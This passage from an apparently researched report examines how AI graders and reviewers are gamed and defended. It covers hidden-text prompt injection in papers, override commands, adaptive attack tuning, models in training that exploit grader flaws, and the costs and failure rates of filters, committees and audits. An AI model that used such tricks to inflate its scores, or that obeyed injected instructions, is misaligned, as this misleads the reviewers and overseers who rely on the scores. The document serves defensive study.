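- If κ is below 1, no rule that rewards better results can do this. If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each score, the student could match it with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 of copying. Then κ would be 2/3, and no weighting would make the student study.

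If one easy trick raises an AI grader's ratings on every criterion, κ is close to zero, and giving soundness more weight than presentation would not help. In the Oxford group's experiment, rewriting the abstracts raised the soundness rating more than the presentation rating.

Adding an independent check whose score only real work can raise brings κ back to 1, but the check may need most of the weight. Suppose an hour spent on a trick adds 50 points to an AI grader's score and none to the check's, while an hour of real work adds 5 points to each. Real work raises the weighted total more than the trick only if the AI grader's score has less than 10% of the weight.

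Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows how much each action improves each result, and that people choose the best plan available. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this line of work to people who don't fully understand the rule. A model in training doesn't plan its effort, so even when κ is below 1, it may improve without gaming the grader until it happens to produce a trick that raises its score.

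### Where greater accuracy does help

How well a grader's accuracy predicts training results depends on the prompts used to measure it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared the accuracy of reward models with how much language models improved when trained on their scores. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a general benchmark, correlated negatively with improvement. Accuracy on prompts similar to those used in training was a better predictor, but even that measurement can become outdated because training changes the answers that the grader scores.

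The kind of error a grader makes also matters, because a grader rewards gaming by accepting bad answers, not by rejecting good ones. *Checking the Checkers* cites an AI grader that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Another grader, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. If half of all answers were right, the two graders would have similar accuracy, about 75% and 79%, but the first would accept about 17 times as many wrong answers.

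This comparison is rough because the two graders faced different tests. The wrong answers in the second grader's test were artificially corrupted, and they may be easier to reject than answers written to fool the grader. Rejecting many right answers also harms training, as happened with the models that stopped naming the capitals of former states.

The best evidence that a better grader can resist gaming comes from Wang's training runs on word problems, where Wang tested the graders on the kind of wrong answers that the models later exploited. But even the strongest grader only kept the model from getting worse at solving the problems.

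## Which defences make a grader harder to game, and what do they cost?

A defence can act on the text before the grader reads it, on how the grader judges it, or on the decision people base on the score. Filters for hidden text cost little to run and stop many plain commands, but they miss all visible rewording, which hides nothing. Using several different graders, or comparing texts with each other, can stop more kinds of attack but costs several times as much.

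*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) describes one of the broadest tests so far, in which a program called RobustJudge ran 15 attacks on AI graders and tried eight defences. None of the eight offered the best balance of robustness, usefulness and cost. The researchers also found previously unreported weaknesses in a commercial grader on Alibaba's PAI platform and told the company. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, which summarizes the work, the tests covered 12 models. Alibaba's grader resisted ordinary attacks, but a combination of attacks raised its subscores from about 1.5 to over 6.

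### Reading the page as well as the file

Software can look for hidden instructions by extracting a paper's stored characters, recognizing the letters in an image of each page, and comparing the two results. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on protecting peer review, proposes a check with two independent views of the text as its first layer of defence.

This comparison should reveal white text and altered fonts. It will probably also report harmless differences that someone has to sort out, since character recognition makes mistakes with equations and tables. It can miss faint writing inside a figure if neither reading picks it up.

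A simpler option is to give the grader only images of the pages. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Give a Positive Review Only* that the white text in their attacks would then not reach the grader. But the grader may also be less accurate. AAAI's AI reviewer misread equations and tables until the organizers also gave it a text version of each paper.

Other detectors look for suspicious content. In *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026), an AI grader that looked for attacks flagged every clean paper, which made it useless as a detector. A better method split each paper into chunks and used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning, to search the chunks for attacks. It caught 92.9% of text attacks and 90.3% of visual attacks, and flagged at most about 0.1% of clean papers.

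The embedding search also caught hidden instructions in all 17 real papers tested. The AI grader caught only 11, which is odd because it had flagged every clean paper. Seventeen papers is a small sample, so a method that catches only 84% of attacks would still catch all 17 about one time in twenty.

### Why most alarms can be false

Raina and colleagues tried to detect their short attack phrases by how unnatural they made a text. Their measure, based on perplexity, was

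u(x) = −(1 / |x|) · log P(x)

where |x| is the length of the text and P(x) is the probability that a language model, here Mistral 7B, gives it. A strange phrase makes the text less probable and raises u. The detector flags every text above a chosen threshold.

The researchers tested the detector on eight phrases, using samples in which half the texts contained the phrase. Precision, the share of flagged texts that had been attacked, ranged from 53.9% to 78.5%. Recall, the share of attacked texts that the detector flagged, ranged from 78.8% to 98.8%.

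For one two-word phrase, the detector had 63.5% precision and 79.4% recall. In a sample of 1,000 attacked and 1,000 clean texts, it would flag 794 of the attacked texts. At 63.5% precision, it would flag about 1,250 texts in total, including about 456 clean ones, or 46% of the clean texts.

Real attacks are much rarer than in that sample. Suppose a testing company grades 10,000 texts and 1% of them contain the phrase:

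- Attacked texts flagged: 100 × 0.794 ≈ 79
- Clean texts flagged: 9,900 × 0.456 ≈ 4,514
- Share of flags that are right: 79 / (79 + 4,514) ≈ 1.7%

The company would have to check nearly 4,600 texts to find 79 cheats. Even at the highest precision in the study (78.5%, with 85.1% recall), the detector would flag 23% of clean texts, so under 4% of its flags would be right here. For half the flags to be right, a detector with 79.4% recall could flag no more than 0.8% of clean texts. If the embedding search's results held up in practice, it would meet that standard, and about 90% of its flags would be right.

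Raina and colleagues chose each threshold to give the highest F1, a score that combines precision and recall. When half the sample is attacked, flagging everything gives an F1 of 67%, and the detector's lowest F1 was about 70%. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

Perplexity detectors also catch only unusual wording. They would have little to detect in the *AdvJudge-Zero* strings, to which a language model assigns high probability, or in the Oxford group's rewritten abstracts, which were almost as predictable as the originals.

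Another idea is to paraphrase every text before grading it, which would break up an odd phrase. Raina and colleagues reject this for graders because paraphrasing also changes the fluency and style that the grader may have to judge.

### What three filters miss together

Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, combined a perplexity check with two other filters. One was a set of rules that searched for typical wordings of injected commands. The other was a small language model trained to classify prompts as harmless or adversarial. The table shows the share of attacks that each filter failed to detect:

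| Attack | Perplexity | Rules | Classifier | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 45.3% | 32.1% | 39.8% | 18.5% |
| Rare words, then a command | 38.2% | 42.5% | 45.6% | 22.3% |
| Misleading context, then a command | 52.7% | 58.3% | 61.2% | 35.6% |
| Text tuned by an adaptive search | 58.4% | 63.7% | 67.5% | 42.1% |

The filters tend to miss the same attacks. If their mistakes were independent, all three together would miss about 25% of the tuned texts, but they missed 42.1%.

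*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan's doctoral thesis, repeats the figures in the last row but calls them attack success rates. The earlier paper defines them as the share of attacks that go undetected, and an undetected attack may still fail to change the score. Without filters, 73.8% of attempts with the tuned texts succeeded on the most vulnerable grader, meaning they changed the score by at least two points or reversed a comparison. If detection and success were unrelated, about 31% of attempts (0.421 × 0.738) would get past all three filters and succeed.

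The thesis also reports that a three-layer defence cut the attack success rate from about 90% to between 15% and 25%. These figures come from a competition in which attackers tried to make a model reveal a secret, so they don't show how well the defence would protect a grader.

None of the paper's metrics counts how many clean texts the filters flag, so the harm to honest authors is unknown. The perplexity example suggests that it could be large.

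### Separating instructions from the graded text

Maloyan and Namiot mention StruQ, a system that sends the grader's instructions and the author's text through separate channels. Headings or quotation marks around the text separate the two less securely because an author can imitate them.

It also helps to separate the search for attacks from the grading. Zhou and colleagues hid instructions in 100 ICLR papers and tuned them until DeepSeek's model raised its average rating from 7.06 to a perfect 10. They tried three defences. In one, the same model looked for an attack and rated the paper in a single request. In the other two, a separate detector checked the paper first, and a program removed any injected text the detector found before the reviewer read the paper.

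| Defence | Attacks detected | Average rating | Papers rated over 1.5 points too high | Papers rated over 1.5 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and rating in one request | 99% | 7.27 | 25 | 17 |
| Separate detector | 88% | 7.38 | 12 | 0 |
| Separate detector with the role of a reviewer | 97% | 7.14 | 3 | 0 |

"Too high" and "too low" are relative to the same paper's rating without hidden text. With the one-request defence, 42 of the 100 papers were still off by more than 1.5 points. The errors partly cancelled out, so the average, which is close to the original 7.06, makes the defence look more successful than it was.

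The 17 ratings that were too low are a problem even if those papers seem to deserve them, because innocent authors would get the same penalty at a conference that hides its own traps in papers. Removing the text before grading avoids this and takes one more request per paper. All 100 papers contained an attack, so these results don't show how often the detector would remove harmless text from a clean paper.

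### Changing the question the grader answers

Changing only the wording of the grading prompt can shift robustness by up to 40 percentage points, according to the summary of RobustJudge in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Trying several prompts before choosing one is therefore a precaution that takes little effort, though a prompt that resists known attacks may fail against new ones.

Comparative scoring stops most short phrases that an attacker has tuned on another model, because the phrase has to work against every rival text. It takes far more computation than absolute scoring. Ranking 16 texts takes 16 absolute scores, or 16 × 15 = 240 comparisons if the grader sees every pair in both orders. Ranking the 22,977 papers that AAAI's system reviewed would take about 528 million comparisons. Comparing every pair is therefore practical only for a shortlist, and it doesn't stop an answer that replaces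 the real comparison with a fake one.

Maloyan and Namiot also recommend comparison, partly because their attacks reversed verdicts less often than they succeeded overall. This is weak evidence because they counted every reversed verdict as a success, so reversals could not have outnumbered successes.

A reference answer helps a grader reject a complete solution with the wrong result. Zhao and colleagues found that it doesn't reliably make the grader reject blank answers or stock openings, though in mathematics it helps to hide the question from the grader as well. Someone has to write and check the reference answers, and a scientific paper has no single correct review that could serve as one.

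Simple rules can reject blank or repeated answers with almost no overhead, but in Lyu and colleagues' training runs, a model soon learned to exploit another flaw. When a rule can check the result itself, such as the number in an arithmetic answer, it works better as a replacement for the AI grader than as an addition to it.

Developers can also train a grader on degenerate answers labeled as wrong. Raina and colleagues preferred detection because retraining takes a lot of computing and can make a model worse at its job. Maloyan adds that a model trained to resist one kind of attack may remain open to others, and sometimes becomes more vulnerable to them. Still, xVerify was almost free of the simplest flaws in Lyu and colleagues' study.

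### How much do more graders help?

Maloyan and Namiot had committees of different models vote on each text. The tuned texts succeeded 39.4% of the time against three graders, 26.8% against five and 19.3% against seven. The thesis compares the 19.3% rate with 73.8% for Gemma 3 4B, the most vulnerable single grader.

A team that could run only one grader would not choose the weakest. Attacks succeeded 42.9% of the time against Claude 3 Opus alone. A committee of three was hardly better and used about three times as much computing. Seven graders more than halved the rate with about seven times the computing, though grading need not take much longer if they all run at once.

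Voting helps less when each grader is easy to fool. Texts tuned to fool GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus succeeded about 44% of the time. If seven graders were each fooled at that rate independently, a majority would be wrong 38% of the time, about twice the rate in the experiment.

The likely explanation is that a text tuned to one grader often fails on the others, as the thesis also suggests. Tuned texts transferred between the two leading models 31.8% of the time. If seven graders each erred independently at that rate, a majority would be wrong about 15% of the time, which is closer to the 19.3% the researchers found. An attacker who could tune a text on the whole committee would therefore probably do better.

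A committee of graders doesn't correct errors that its members share, such as a preference for confident prose or a tendency to wrongly reject the same work.

### Limiting what a score can decide

Disagreement among a committee's graders can show which texts a person should review. Maloyan and Namiot required at least 60% of the graders to agree, and the thesis proposes sending texts below such a threshold to a person. With seven graders, a vote of four to three is 57% agreement, so a person would decide. A trick that works on nearly all the graders produces high agreement and passes this check.

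People should therefore also read some texts on which the graders agree, especially those with the highest scores. In the earlier example of 1,000 papers, 50 contained a trick, and those 50 received 45 of the 64 top marks. Ten random papers would include a gamed one about 40% of the time, while ten top-marked papers would almost certainly include several. Readers need to see the extracted text as well as the page, or they may miss hidden instructions. They should also read some low-scoring papers, since graders can underrate good work.

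A stronger limit is to have people make every accept or reject decision, or to have the AI reviewer give no score at all, as AAAI did. This protects the decisions only if the people making them read the papers themselves, which takes most of the time the grader was supposed to save.

Organizers can also limit how often an author sees a score. The adaptive search in the thesis made up to 1,000 queries for each attack, which would be impossible with one score per submission. But authors can practise on another model, or on the organizers' own model if it is public and they guess which one it is. Texts tuned on open models worked on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus 35.2% of the time.

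### Defences that the attacker knows about

A detector's verdict is also a proxy, so authors can game it as they game a grade. Testing a detector on old attacks shows how well it recognizes texts whose authors weren't trying to avoid it. Once authors know about the detector, they will change the features of their texts that it checks.

Zhou and colleagues tested their one-request defence by asking a model to write hidden instructions that would evade it. The model got one try per paper, with no further tuning. The defence had caught 99 of the 100 earlier attacks but only 24 of these. Thirty papers scored more than 1.5 points too high, including nine undetected papers with perfect scores.

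The defence still had some value, because avoiding detection made the instructions less effective. The average rating rose to 8.11, compared with 10 when there was no defence. But a conference that relied on the 99% figure would have badly overestimated its protection. The researchers ran this test only on the one-request defence, so the separate detector's 97% was also measured against attackers who didn't know about it.

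GPT-5's ratings show a similar pattern without any added detector. A hidden recommendation to accept the paper raised its average rating by 0.82 points. When the researchers added an explicit command to ignore earlier instructions, the gain fell to 0.20 points, probably because the model's training covers such commands. A hidden note that looked like ordinary review guidelines raised the rating by 1.24 points.

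### An audit before relying on a grader

A team can test its whole system, including the filters and the rule for turning scores into decisions, in five steps:

1. *Degenerate answers.* Submit blanks, punctuation marks, stock openings, the question itself and one fixed reply to everything. Count the passes separately for each kind of question, since the rates can differ greatly.
2. *Edits that preserve merit.* Change the length, tone and wording of real texts, and have experts confirm, without knowing which version is which, that the merit is the same. Grade some unchanged texts again to see how far scores move by chance. If the grader already gives nearly everything high marks, include changes meant to lower its scores.
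3. *Fresh graders.* Let someone search for high-scoring versions of a text, then grade the winners again. Any gain that disappears when the same model grades them again was luck. Any further loss with a different model suggests that the search exploited the first model's own preferences. Experts can judge how much of the remaining gain the text deserves.
4. *A hidden set with known quality.* Keep a collection of texts that neither the grader's developers nor the authors have seen, and have experts rate them. Add gamed texts and check how many of the highest scores are deserved, as well as the average accuracy. Count how many clean texts the filters flag.
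5. *An informed attacker.* Give someone outside the team a full description of the defences and a fixed number of attempts, such as 1,000, and see what gets through.

Small samples can make a grader look safer than it is. Maloyan's thesis uses a standard bound for the number of texts needed to estimate a rate:

n ≥ ln(2 / δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the acceptable error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With 50 texts and a δ of 5%, the error could be as large as 19 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes 738 texts. For rare failures, even 300 tests without a single wrong pass are consistent with a true rate of 1%.

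Checking that a grader repeats its own verdicts is much easier, but it doesn't replace these tests. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini judge 100 pairs of answers. The graders rarely changed their verdicts when asked again. When the researchers argued for the answer that the grader had rejected, 49% of verdicts reversed, and claims that experts disagreed were especially effective. In a separate test, the researchers chose which answer to argue for without regard to the first verdict. This changed 19.4% of verdicts, but they moved toward that answer no more often than after a neutral request to reconsider. Arguing can therefore change a verdict without reliably moving it toward the answer argued for, so appeals should go to a person.

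AAAI's reviews cost under a dollar each, and at that rate grading 738 papers would cost less than $738. Paying experts to establish the papers' true quality would cost far more, but the team can reuse their ratings as long as the set stays hidden. The team should rerun the audit whenever it changes the model or the prompt.
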